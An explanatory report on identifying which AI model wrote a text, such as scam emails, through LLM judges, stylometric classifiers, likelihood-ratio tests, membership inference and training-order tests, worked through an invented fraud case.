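| Judge | Right developer: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google texts | Right developer: texts from the other eight | Exact model: all texts |
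|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The figures in the first column are astonishing, but they answer a question that an investigator can't ask. They tell us how often the judge says "Anthropic" when Claude wrote the text. The investigator has the judge's answer and needs to know how often it is right. Fable 5.2 said "Anthropic" for 587 texts, and Claude had written 297 of them, or 51%. It said "OpenAI" for 776 texts and was right about 39%. It gave these two names to most texts by xAI and MiniMax, about half of those by Zhipu, and over a third of those by Moonshot. (The last three are Chinese developers.)

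Other answers are more reliable. When Fable 5.2 named one of the eight smaller developers, it was right 79% of the time. It recognized all 374 Google texts and, based on the published counts, answered "Google" at most 485 times, so that answer was right at least 77% of the time. All of these percentages depend on the mix of texts tested, which came from 34 models, 21 of them made by the smaller developers. Fraudsters will use a different mix of models, and a later section explains how to adjust for that.

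Fable 5.2 usually recognized texts by earlier Kimi and Qwen models but mistook most texts by their successors for Claude's or GPT's. It named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5, 77% of those by Kimi K2.6 and none of those by the next release, Kimi K3. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Fable 5.2 recognized 89% of texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B but 1% of those by Qwen3.8 27B, most of which it attributed to GPT. It also attributed most texts by Qwen3.8 Max, xAI's Grok 4.7 and MiniMax M3 to GPT.

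Desai and colleagues checked whether the judges just guess a famous name when they don't recognize a text. They used Burrows's Delta, a standard measure of stylistic distance. They measured the frequencies of the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting, then converted each to a z-score, the number of standard deviations a text is above or below the average. The distance between two models is the average absolute difference between their z-scores, so identical styles have a distance of 0.

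Two random halves of a single model's output were about 0.2 apart. The newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models, except Qwen3.8 27B, were only 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest Claude or GPT model. By this measure, these models write like Claude or GPT, which fits reports that their developers distilled the American models. The judges' mistakes thus mostly reflect a real resemblance, but they could still lead an investigator to send Anthropic a request about emails that came from Kimi K3.

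The judges are nearly useless for dating a text. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. For the 2026 texts, it usually named an older model from the same developer, presumably because its training data contained more text by that model. If it attributes an email to Claude Opus 4, the investigator should keep "Claude" as a possibility and ignore the specific version.

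Each judge also had to explain its answer. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon largely agreed on how the three big developers' models write:

- GPT hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence, likes aphorisms, uses curly quotation marks and leaves out the comma before "and" in a list.
- Claude treats opposing views charitably, has a dry wit, ends quietly and puts spaces around its dashes.
- Gemini piles up adjectives and clichés, mixes curly and straight quotation marks, and invents named sources in news articles. The judges also recognized it by its default names.

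Software can alter some of these habits. Email programs and website builders may convert quotation marks or dashes automatically, so the investigator should check whether the operators' own template uses the same characters before treating them as evidence. The explanations also sound just as convincing when they are wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also produced profiles of GPT and Claude, but most of the traits they listed were just as common in other developers' texts.

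Asking a frontier model is a quick, inexpensive and reasonable way to start a list of candidates. If Fable 5.2 attributes the emails in the invented case to Claude, the list should include Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as well as Claude. The investigator can then train a classifier on samples from every model on the list, so that its training data at least includes Kimi K3's writing.

### Other languages and program code

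A classifier works well in many languages if it has trained on them. In *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*, La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on news articles in 18 languages. People wrote some of the articles, and seven models, all now old, wrote others from the same headlines. These articles resemble an influence operation's output about as closely as the text in any experiment here. The best classifiers trained on all 18 languages reached an average F1 of 0.93 across the eight kinds of author, compared with 0.125 for guessing.

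When the researchers trained on one language and tested on all 18, the best result was 0.43 for English, 0.56 for Spanish and 0.68 for Russian. The researchers attribute Russian's advantage to its many word endings, which may push the classifier to learn patterns that other languages share. English transferred worst, although it is the language in which an investigator is most likely to find ready-made tools. Outside its training language, a classifier also tended to name one model far too often. This was Meta's OPT after training on English and a model called Eagle after training on Russian.

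Modarres and colleagues found much the same with newer models. Their classifier scored 86.4% in Persian and 83.6% in Chinese when trained and tested in the same language, but averaged 33.4% when trained in one language and tested in another. An investigator tracing emails written in Polish therefore needs comparison samples in Polish.

Frontier models don't seem to have this difficulty. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 opinion pieces in Bulgarian, French, Hindi, Japanese, Polish, Russian and Spanish. It named the right developer for 98.2% of those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models and 15.8% of the rest, almost the same as in English. Models wrote all of these pieces directly in the language of the test. If a scammer's software translated the email, the results of Fu and colleagues are the better guide.

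An investigator can also try to attribute a fraudulent website's code separately. The classifier that Mikros cites, which distinguished two GPT versions, worked on programs. Code has the advantage that operators rarely reword it. But the code may come from a different model than the emails, especially if the operators used an online website builder, as the fake Polygon page's operators apparently did.

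### Messages of fewer than 150 words

Almost all of this evidence comes from texts much longer than a scam email. Desai and colleagues broke down their results by length for 973 texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, only 29 of which had fewer than 500 words. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 identified the developer of all 29, and Argon missed one. These results are encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and a text under 500 words can still be much longer than a scam email of 80 to 150 words.

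Modarres and colleagues tested 50-word excerpts in the hardest condition, after full paraphrase and the removal of surface cues. Choosing among eight families, the classifier was right about 22% of the time for excerpts from the beginning or middle of an answer, 27% for excerpts from the end, and about 50% for whole answers. It was more accurate on unaltered excerpts. The excerpts came from answers of at least 400 words, so results may differ for a complete 50-word message with a greeting and sign-off.

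Żatuchin reports the best result on text of about the right length. He asked five commercial systems about gifts, company reputations and leading brands: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without web search, Grok, and the search service Perplexity. He cut each answer to its first 800 characters, about 130 words, and trained a classifier on sequences of two to four characters. It identified the right system for 97.8% of 5,028 answers, although no prompt appeared in both training and testing. Replacing brand names and other capitalized words had almost no effect on its accuracy.

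That figure is too optimistic for fraud. A classifier using only 24 layout statistics, such as the rate of bullet points and bold type, still reached 95.8%, but most emails have little of either. Accuracy also depended on the questions being similar. When Żatuchin held out each kind of Valentine's gift question in turn, the classifier chose correctly among three systems only 60% to 77% of the time.

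The classifier failed worst when the conditions changed. For one group of questions, Żatuchin had used a different script, turned on web search, and often asked for sources. After training on everything else, the classifier recognized all 120 of Perplexity's answers in this group but none of Grok's 120. The version of Grok may also have differed, since he had not recorded it for the earlier questions. A fraudster's software has its own system prompt and settings, which the investigator doesn't know, so the emails will always be written under different conditions from the classifier's training data.

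Having 60 emails helps the investigator in the invented case, but less so if the classifier keeps making the same mistake. If a classifier choosing among eight models were right about a quarter of the time on a single email and spread its errors evenly, it would name the true model about 15 times and each of the others about six times, so the true model would usually stand out. But La Cava and colleagues' results with OPT show that errors are not spread evenly. When a classifier repeatedly falls back on the same wrong model, more emails only make the mistake look more certain. If the operators produced all 60 emails from one prompt, the emails also share any peculiarities that prompt caused.

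A test built around the case is better. The investigator can have every candidate model write several hundred emails of 80 to 150 words, in the same language as the real emails and from many different prompts. Some prompts should supply a script to reword, since the operators may have done that. Before training the classifier, the investigator should clean the real emails as for a passage search, remove names too, and delete anything the prompts supplied from the models' emails.

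The advantage of complex classifiers over simple ones varies, so the investigator can try both kinds and keep the one that does better on prompts left out of training. *Two Birds with One Stone* (Rao, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) compared simple classifiers based on word counts with fine-tuned language models on nine collections of text generated by older models. On the hardest collection, the simple classifiers averaged an F1 of 46.8% and the language models 71%. But Modarres and colleagues found that a small neural network did only slightly better than logistic regression on the same features.

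The investigator should then test the classifier on sets of 60 emails from each candidate model, because the real evidence is a set of 60. Suppose the classifier attributes 31 of the real emails to Claude. If it usually attributes 28 to 40 emails to Claude in sets that Claude wrote, and 20 to 33 in sets that Kimi K3 wrote, the result fits both models and the investigator cannot choose between them on style. If it never attributes more than 15 emails to Claude in Kimi K3's sets, the result favors Claude over Kimi K3 quite strongly. A count of 31 might also come from a model that the investigator never sampled.

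## Testing text against a model's weights and training records

A style classifier uses samples of a model's writing. If the model is open-weight, the investigator can also run it on the emails and calculate how likely it was to write them. A developer that has the records of a training run can test whether a text depends on that run.

### Comparing a text's probability under each model

The investigator feeds an email to each candidate model and records the probability that the model gives to each token in it, based on the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities soon becomes too small to handle, so the investigator adds their natural logarithms instead. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.61. The investigator picks the model with the highest total as the best match.

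The difference between a text's total log-probabilities under two models is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In an invented example, Llama gives a 300-token text an average log-probability of −2.00 per token, and Qwen gives it −2.05. The gap of 0.05 makes the typical token only about 5% more probable under Llama, but over 300 tokens it adds up to 15. The text is therefore e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times as probable under Llama as under Qwen.

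An investigator comparing two models should use the total log-probability each assigns to the text, because averages per token are only comparable when both models divide text into tokens in the same way. Suppose one model splits an email into 130 tokens with an average of −2.0, and another splits it into 150 tokens with an average of −1.8. The totals are −260 and −270, so the first model matches the email better despite its lower average.

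If model A wrote the text, the expected log-probability gap per token between A and another model B is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *p*(A) × log(*p*(A) / *p*(B)) over every token in the vocabulary, where *p*(A) and *p*(B) are the probabilities that the two models give to that token. The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise, so A's lead over B tends to grow with the length of the text. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) proved in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* that the chance of choosing the wrong model falls exponentially with length, as long as the models differ by some minimum amount. Closely related models may differ very little, and with a gap of 0.005 per token instead of 0.05, 300 tokens give a likelihood ratio of only 4.5.

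Tests of the method covered Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen. Each model received the first 30 tokens of 500 news articles and 500 Wikipedia passages and wrote 300-token versions. The method wrongly attributed at most 2% of other models' texts to the model being tested. It missed at most 4% of a model's own texts, except for Llama 3, where it missed 14% of the news texts and 10% of the Wikipedia texts, probably because the comparison included Llama 2. Sniffer, an earlier tool from *Origin Tracing and Detecting of LLMs* (2023), also worked when its users had the candidate models themselves, though stronger models were harder to trace.

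These conditions favored the method. The true model was always among the four, nobody had edited the text, and the prompt was only the opening of an article, with no hidden instructions.

### How prompts, settings and edits weaken the result

A fraudster's model writes an email in response to a prompt that the investigator usually doesn't have. "Dear Margaret" is a very probable opening if the prompt names Margaret and an improbable one otherwise. Without the prompt, every candidate's total log probability falls, but by different amounts. If Llama's total in the invented example fell by 62 and Qwen's by 50, the log ratio would drop from 15 to 3, or about 20 to 1 in favor of Llama. If Llama's fell by 70 instead, the ratio would wrongly favor Qwen by about 150 to 1.

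Two studies show how much the prompt matters when probabilities are used to separate AI text from human text, an easier task than identifying which model wrote a text. In *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (2024), knowing the prompt raised the AUC of every detector tested by at least 0.1. AUC is the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen AI text above a randomly chosen human one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. In *Glimpse* (2024), which used GPT-4 to score texts, accuracy was 0.73 with no prompt and 0.97 with the best of four generic prompts the researchers wrote by hand, so even a rough prompt can make up for much of what is lost when the real one is unknown.

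The investigator can therefore write, say, 20 plausible prompts, calculate the email's probability given each one, and average the 20 probabilities for each model. If one of the prompts is exactly right, averaging lowers the true model's log-probability by at most log 20, or about 3. In practice none will be exactly right, and the loss could be larger.

The investigator also doesn't know the sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.5, a model draws from different probabilities than those calculated at the standard temperature of 1, so it's worth repeating the calculation at several temperatures. Many programs also exclude improbable tokens. The investigator should not exclude them from the calculation, because a single word that the operator changed by hand could then have a probability of zero and rule out the true model.

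Radvand and colleagues measured the effect of settings and edits, again on the task of telling AI text from human text, with a small stand-in model doing the scoring. They set the test to flag 5% of human texts wrongly. For open models that had not been trained to chat, it caught 91% of texts when the model always took the most probable token and 54% when it drew at random. Edits had the following effect on texts from all the models together:

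| Change to the text | AI texts caught |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Misspellings | 79.8% |
| Paraphrase | 74.2% |
| Added spaces | 60.8% |
| Synonyms swapped in | 48.6% |

An investigator can delete added spaces but can't recover a word that was replaced with a synonym. The true model did not generate the new word, and a rival model may assign it a higher probability. If an operator changed four words in the 300-token example and each change lowered Llama's log-probability by 1.5 more than Qwen's, the log ratio would fall from 15 to 9, which is still about 8,000 to 1. The test can therefore withstand light editing alone, but it may fail if the prompt is also unknown.

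### Closed models

For many commercial models the calculation isn't possible. According to Radvand and colleagues, OpenAI, Cohere and Google provide token probabilities through some of their interfaces, but Anthropic's interface for Claude does not. One can estimate the probabilities by repeatedly asking the model for the next token. In most of their tests, about 1,000 samples per token gave nearly the same results as the exact probabilities. At that rate, 8,000 tokens of email would require about eight million requests per model, and far more with 20 different prompts.

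A cheaper approach is to build a substitute for each closed model from its published or purchased output. *kNNProxy* (2026) did this for GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2, then attributed each text to the model whose substitute gave it the highest probability. These attributions were right 84% of the time on average. In most of the mistakes, Claude was confused with Llama 2 or PaLM 2.

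All four of those models are old, and a fraudster's model will often be newer than the samples. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with ATLAS, a method that learns from samples how each family writes and compares a text's probability under each family. When both the subject matter and the model version differed from the training samples, ATLAS named the right family 74% of the time, nine percentage points better than the strongest alternative. It also identified the known teacher of every distilled model tested, so it too might lead an investigator from a student model's emails to the wrong developer.

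Cases like CopyCop, where the suspected models are open, are easier. Using prompts based on the leaked notes, an analyst could have calculated the probability of the network's articles under the original Llama 3, the two uncensored versions of it that Recorded Future suspected, and several other uncensored models. Even if the results for the two suspected versions had been too similar to tell them apart, the comparison might have shown whether the model was a Llama.

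### Membership inference answers a different question

Researchers use the same probabilities for membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. It is easy to confuse with attribution, which tests whether the model wrote the text and is what an investigator wants to know. If Llama wrote a scam email last month, that email was not in its training data, whereas a Bible verse almost certainly was, though Llama did not write it. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025), a paper on tracing the teachers of distilled models, also separates finding a text's source model from finding out what a model memorized.

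Membership inference could still help with a copied passage, such as the beehive sentence in the invented case. If the investigator could show that one candidate model had trained on the sentence and another had not, that would be some reason to favor the first as the source.

The simplest test calculates the text's loss, its average negative log-probability per token, and classifies the text as training data if the loss is below some threshold. This fails on easy text such as "Thank you for your patience", which any good model gives a low loss. The usual remedy is to compare the suspected model with a reference model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that a text may be memorized if it is probable only under the suspected model, whereas a text that is probable under both is merely easy.

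The strongest tests use many reference models. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced one such test, the likelihood-ratio attack, in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. The tester trains some models on data that includes the text and others on data that doesn't, then checks which group the suspected model more closely resembles. Carlini and colleagues also argued that tests should be judged by how many training texts they find while wrongly flagging at most one in a thousand texts that were not in the training data, rather than by average accuracy. Most earlier tests did badly by that standard.

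### The record on large models

Duan, Suri and colleagues, in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), tried five tests for detecting training texts on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The AUC, which is the chance that a test ranks a training text above one the model never saw, stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except program code, where it reached 0.72. They attributed these results to the enormous amount of training data, most of which a model sees only about once, and to the overlap between texts. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training data also occurred in it. The tests also failed on lightly edited texts. When Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of a training text, the tests often classified it as unseen with more confidence than they did texts the model had never seen.

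Some papers still report much better scores. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.77 and 0.87 for an existing method on WikiMIA, which treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from after 2023 as unseen. But old and new articles differ in subject and wording. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a simple word-counting classifier, with no access to any model, recognized 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones. The classifier did far better than the best membership test on the same articles, so the high scores probably reflect the date of the text.

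Wang and colleagues removed this flaw by stopping partway through a model's training. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the text the model had already seen was the same kind as the text it had not yet seen. On Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, six published tests scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none did significantly better than guessing.

None of those six uses many reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether that was the problem in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models of up to one billion parameters and ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 reference models for each target. The attack beat guessing, but under normal training conditions its AUC ranged from 0.55 to just under 0.70, and the largest model was among the hardest to attack. Training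 a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. Repeating this on a commercial model would mean paying for 128 similar training runs.

The newest large comparison, *OLMo-Detect*, is no more encouraging. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using seen and unseen texts matched on quality, date and vocabulary. The best average AUC was 0.68. Two tests reached it, including one of the simplest, which divides a text's loss by its compressed file size. Curated mathematics problems were fairly easy to recognize, but the compression test averaged only 0.59 on pretraining data, which resembles a personal finance blog more closely. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the seen and unseen texts, AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42.

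Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on large models, but only when the tests combine many documents. An investigator might use this approach to check whether a model had trained on an entire blog or archive of investment newsletters, but it won't help with a single sentence.

### Why a high score is not proof of training

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that even a more accurate test would not give convincing proof without a known false-positive rate, which is the chance that the test would flag the text if the model had never trained on it. Measuring that rate would require retraining the model without the text, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do so.

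They argue that the available shortcuts don't work. Testing the method on texts newer than the model has the same problem as WikiMIA. It also can't show how the model responds to one specific text, which may be unusual even if the model behaves normally on a thousand others. Comparing a published text with unpublished drafts, as some researchers have proposed, fails because people quote and discuss published texts, so a model can pick up the wording without having trained on the original.

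Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof: a random string the owner added to the text beforehand, a watermark in the text, and the extraction of a long passage from the model. The random string most clearly provides what the other tests lack, a limit on the chance of a false positive. Suppose a publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article, and the model ranks that number among the 1,000 most probable out of a billion possibilities. If the model had never seen the article, the chance of this would be at most one in a million.

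Fraudsters' sources will seldom contain such a number, so the investigator has to rely on extraction. For the beehive sentence, this means running the completion test on candidate models, with control passages. A successful completion would still count even if the membership score were poor, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well their attack recognized a text and how extractable it was.

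### The training-order test

The random number gives a valid false-positive rate because somebody drew it at random. Kuditipudi and colleagues noticed that most training runs already contain something random, the order of the training data, which developers normally shuffle first. Models retain data from late in training somewhat better than data from early in training, so a model's behavior should correlate slightly with the order of its own training data and with no other order.

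If the suspected model will answer queries, the test has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of passages from the developer's training data, for example 100,000 passages of 64 tokens, and note when in training each one occurred.
2. Find the log-probability that the suspected model gives to each passage.
3. Subtract the log-probability that an unrelated reference model gives to the same passage, because some passages are easier to predict than others.
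4. Rank the passages by this difference and by their place in the training order, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The result is a p-value, the chance of a correlation at least this high if the suspected model had nothing to do with the training run. In that case, the developer's shuffle cannot have influenced the suspected model, so any other order was just as likely to produce the same correlation. One could reshuffle the order 999 times and recalculate the correlation each time. If the real order gave a higher correlation than all 999, the p-value would be one in 1,000. Rank correlations have a formula that makes the reshuffling unnecessary. The argument holds whatever the training data contains and however alike two models write, whereas membership inference needs knowledge of a model that nobody has trained.

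The correlations are typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large enough sample makes them detectable. A correlation of 0.02 over 100,000 passages gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰.

Kuditipudi and colleagues ran the test on over 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. They report p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases, though their tables contain seven exceptions. Four of these were small Pythia models, and in the three clearest failures fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's general ability to predict text. The test also showed that a Pythia model researchers often use was mislabeled. It is documented as trained on data with the duplicates removed, but it matched the order of the original data with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

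If a suspected model returns only text, the tester can send it the start of each passage and check whether it produces the correct next token. With three million passages, this test gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for an OLMo model. Few fraud investigators will be able to run this many queries. The test is affordable on a commercial interface, but a scam chatbot's operators would notice three million messages that break off mid-sentence.

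### Using the training order on text alone

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried two versions that need only the suspect's text. In one, the tester counts how many short word sequences from the text occur in each part of the training data, then checks whether the matches increase toward the end of training. This resembles a corpus search, but the matches' position in the training order matters more than their number. The table gives the median p-values for text from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, either unchanged or after 10% more training.

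| Tokens of text | Unchanged model | After 10% more training |
|---|---|---|
| 640,000 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 1.28 million | 0.025 | 0.26 |
| 6.4 million | 0.002 | 0.093 |
| 19.2 million | 0.0003 | 0.044 |

They say the test needs several hundred thousand tokens, but by these figures it becomes useful only above a million. At 640,000 tokens the p-value is 0.30, which is no evidence. They consider the test unsuitable for short texts such as social media posts, and suggest that a developer might use it to estimate how much of a whole platform's text came from its model.

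The other version needs far less text but much more computing. The developer starts from a saved copy of the model from shortly before the end of training and repeats the rest of training several times, each time with the same data in a new order, to produce sibling models. The developer then calculates the text's log-probability under the released model and each sibling. The score is the released model's log-probability minus the siblings' average, divided by the siblings' standard deviation. If the released model generated the text, it should usually score well above its siblings.

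With tiny models of about three million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, the method gave p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens after repeating only the last 2% of training. For a realistic model, Kuditipudi and colleagues used three existing versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose training ended with the same 50 billion tokens in different orders. They generated 640 tokens with one version and treated the other two as siblings. The median p-value was 0.0014, but the middle half of the results ranged from 0.000001 to 0.06.

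Those p-values are probably too small. The method converts the score into a p-value by assuming that scores follow a normal distribution, but here the standard deviation came from only two siblings. If all three models' results were draws from one normal distribution, a score high enough to give a p-value of 0.0014 would occur by chance about one time in eight. Kuditipudi and colleagues found the conversion slightly conservative on their tiny models, but that doesn't show whether it is reliable with only two siblings. More siblings would help. Each one repeats about 1% of the training run, so 100 of them would take about as much compute as training the model again.

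Fine-tuning also weakens the retraining method. With 32,000 tokens of text, the method lost its power once the tiny model had been fine-tuned on a number of documents equal to 1% of its training data. For a model the size of OLMo 2, 1% is tens of billions of tokens, much more than a fraudster would need to remove a model's refusals, so the test might survive ordinary alterations, but the experiments don't establish that. The OLMo 2 texts also came from versions of the model before post-training, whereas scam emails mostly come from models that have gone through it.

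Only someone who holds the training data in its original order can run these tests, and the retraining method also requires the saved copy of the model. The developers of Pythia and OLMo have published these records. Only the developer could run the tests on Llama, Qwen or any closed model. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a reluctant company could disclose the order of one harmless part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check the result. Unlike a planted fingerprint, the tests require no preparation before release, so a company that kept its records could apply them to a model already in use.

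### The 60 emails

Without the repeated template text, the 60 emails in the invented case come to roughly 8,000 tokens, which is plenty for comparing open-weight candidates. If two models' log-likelihoods differ by 0.05 per token, the log ratio would be 400, or a likelihood ratio with 174 digits. The investigator shouldn't report that number, because it assumes that they have the right prompt and settings. The operators probably used the same ones for every email, so an error in either would push all 60 results in the same direction.

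A safer procedure is to calculate each email's probability under every open candidate, using the same set of guessed prompts, and count how many emails are most probable under each model. The investigator can then check the counts against sets of emails that each candidate generated, as with the style classifier. Some of the real emails may come from a person or a second model. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this with a tool called Anubis, which tests whether most samples in a mixed set come from one model. The paper tested Anubis on program code, so the tool would need new tests on emails.

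If the counts clearly favored Llama over Qwen, the investigator could drop Qwen. But the names on the team page point to Claude, and Claude's probabilities are unavailable. If Claude wrote the emails, one of the open models would still score higher than the others.

Membership inference cannot help with the emails themselves, because they are newer than any model that could have written them. The word-matching version of the training-order test would not work either, because even 640,000 tokens, 80 times as many as the investigator has, were not enough. The retraining method needs only a fraction of the investigator's 8,000 tokens, but for Llama only Meta could run it. A positive result would show that the text depends on that training run, but the text could still have come from a model that someone else built from Llama, such as one of the smaller Llama-based models that DeepSeek fine-tuned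 on its own model's output.

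## Checking whether the true model is on the candidate list

Every test so far compares a text with models the investigator has chosen, and most of them will name one of those models even if none of them wrote the text. Ko and colleagues gave texts by Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to a version of ATLAS that covered only GPT, Claude and Gemini, and it attributed 85.2% of them to Claude. When Claude Fable 5.2 could name any developer, it correctly attributed 77% of the texts by Kimi K2.6 to Moonshot.

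### Why a closed list always gives an answer

A style classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between the candidates' scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same 67%, 24% and 9% as scores of 2, 1 and 0, although the text scores far lower for all three candidates. A high probability may therefore mean only that the other candidates fit even worse.

Calculating a text's probability under open-weight models has the same weakness. Suppose a 300-token email has an average log-probability of −2.9 per token under Llama and −3.0 under Qwen. The email is e³⁰ times as probable under Llama as under Qwen. But if emails that Llama writes average about −2.0, Llama probably didn't write this one either, unless the gap arises because the calculation leaves out the prompt.

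### How well "none of these" works

An open-set method can classify a text as coming from none of the candidate models. The simplest version adds a threshold to an ordinary classifier, which then returns "unknown" if the top candidate's probability is below, say, 80%. A higher threshold correctly rejects more texts from models that aren't on the list, but it also wrongly rejects more texts from models that are.

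Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MultiGhostBench* on 928 books that five recent models wrote in six languages. They left out one model at a time, trained a classifier on the other four, and checked whether it rejected the missing model's books. A missing model generally lowered scores more than an unfamiliar genre did, but the best methods still did well with 10 to 30 training books per model.

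More training data didn't always help. A simple classifier based on word and character sequences improved the most and became the best at this task in five of the six languages, but a fine-tuned language model got worse in Italian, Chinese and English. Greco and colleagues suspect that it became overconfident and assigned unfamiliar books to models it was trained to recognize. An investigator should expect worse results, because the books averaged about 59,000 words, more than eight times the combined length of all 60 emails in the invented case.

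*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) tested this problem on image generators. It randomly divided 27 generators into 17 known and 10 unknown ones, five times over, and the AUC for telling the two groups apart averaged 0.896. Fine-tuned versions of a known generator were the hardest to reject. The classifier also confidently assigned most Midjourney 6 images to a known generator when Midjourney 7 was on the list. If text behaves similarly, a method with Llama on its list will seldom answer "unknown" for a fine-tuned Llama, which does little harm if the investigator only wants the family. But the classifier also failed to reject most images by DALL·E 3 and Grok-2, so a confident answer doesn't guarantee that the true model is in the same family as the one named.

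ATLAS uses an open Qwen model as a neutral reference instead of a confidence threshold. It adapts a separate copy to each family's writing and returns "none" if no adapted copy makes a text more probable than the original does. Ko and colleagues tested this on Falcon3 and Granite 3.0, two models with no reported distillation from GPT, Claude or Gemini. ATLAS returned "none" for 68.2% of Falcon3's texts and 74.6% of Granite 3.0's. At those rates, it would still attribute 15 to 19 of 60 emails by such a model to the wrong family.

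ATLAS did much worse on seven recent models by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, the developer of GLM. It rejected at most 0.4% of their texts, although none of these models was on its list. This is a serious problem for fraud cases, because several of these models write so much like Claude or GPT that ATLAS hardly ever returns "none".

### The argument that attribution is impossible

Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) argue in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* that identifying the exact model is often impossible even with unlimited text. The argument appeared in *PLOS Complex Systems* in February 2026.

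One approach uses a framework that the theorist E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967, and treats a model as the set of texts it can produce. An investigator sees an endless sequence of texts from one model. Every text the model can produce appears at least once, but an opponent chooses the order. The investigator succeeds if, from some point on, the guess is right and never changes.

If the list of models is finite and each can produce a different set of texts, the investigator can succeed by always guessing the most limited model that could have written all the texts seen so far. With an infinite list, this can fail. Suppose one model writes strings of the letter x of any length, and for every number, another model writes only strings up to that length. If the longest string so far has 50 letters, the source could be the unlimited model or the one that stops at 50, and seeing a longer string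 leaves the same ambiguity. Cebrian and colleagues compare this to fine-tuning, since in principle anyone can train a base model to produce any chosen set of texts and nothing else.

Their new theorem applies even to a list of two models. If both can produce the same texts and differ only in how often they produce each one, no method is certain to tell them apart. This case is realistic because a language model can write almost anything with the right prompt. In their example, both models write strings of x's of every length. The first produces odd and even lengths equally often, while five-sixths of the second's strings have odd lengths. An opponent can present each string once, from shortest to longest, so the sequence is the same for both models.

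The proof works because the opponent hides the frequencies. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random samples could reveal the difference between the two models, and a small sample is enough in their example. Each odd string is 0.6 times as probable under the first model as under the second, and each even string is 3 times as probable. If an investigator has 60 random strings and half are odd, the likelihood ratio in favor of the first model is (0.6 × 3)³⁰, or about 46 million.

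They also argue that unlimited data is the most favorable setting for the investigator, so if an infinite number of emails is not enough, 60 could never be. This doesn't follow, because the 60 emails contain information about how often the model tends to write different texts, which the endless sequence lacks. A fraudster's emails roughly reflect those tendencies unless the operators choose among drafts to disguise the source. The proof by Radvand and colleagues that longer texts make errors rarer applies to text generated without such selection.

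### Counting the candidates

The second part of the argument is about the number of possible sources. Cebrian and colleagues used a Stanford University catalog that listed 359 models and 112 datasets in January 2025. They counted each closed model once and each open model 113 times, once as released and once for each dataset somebody could fine-tune it on. The total was over 30,000 and had doubled about every half year since 2019. If developers can combine two datasets, the total rises to about a million and the doubling time falls to 0.36 years.

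Most of these possible models probably don't exist, but the count leaves out private data, such as a criminal group's own scripts. It matters more to an investigator that all 30,000 variants come from at most 359 starting models, which far fewer developers made. The number of variants can double every six months while the number of families stays small.

Cebrian and colleagues also estimate that checking one year of American AI-generated text against every known model would take the Frontier supercomputer about 200 years. By the same method, checking the 8,000 tokens in the invented case would take Frontier about a tenth of a second. The main obstacle is that an investigator can't run closed models or obtain private ones.

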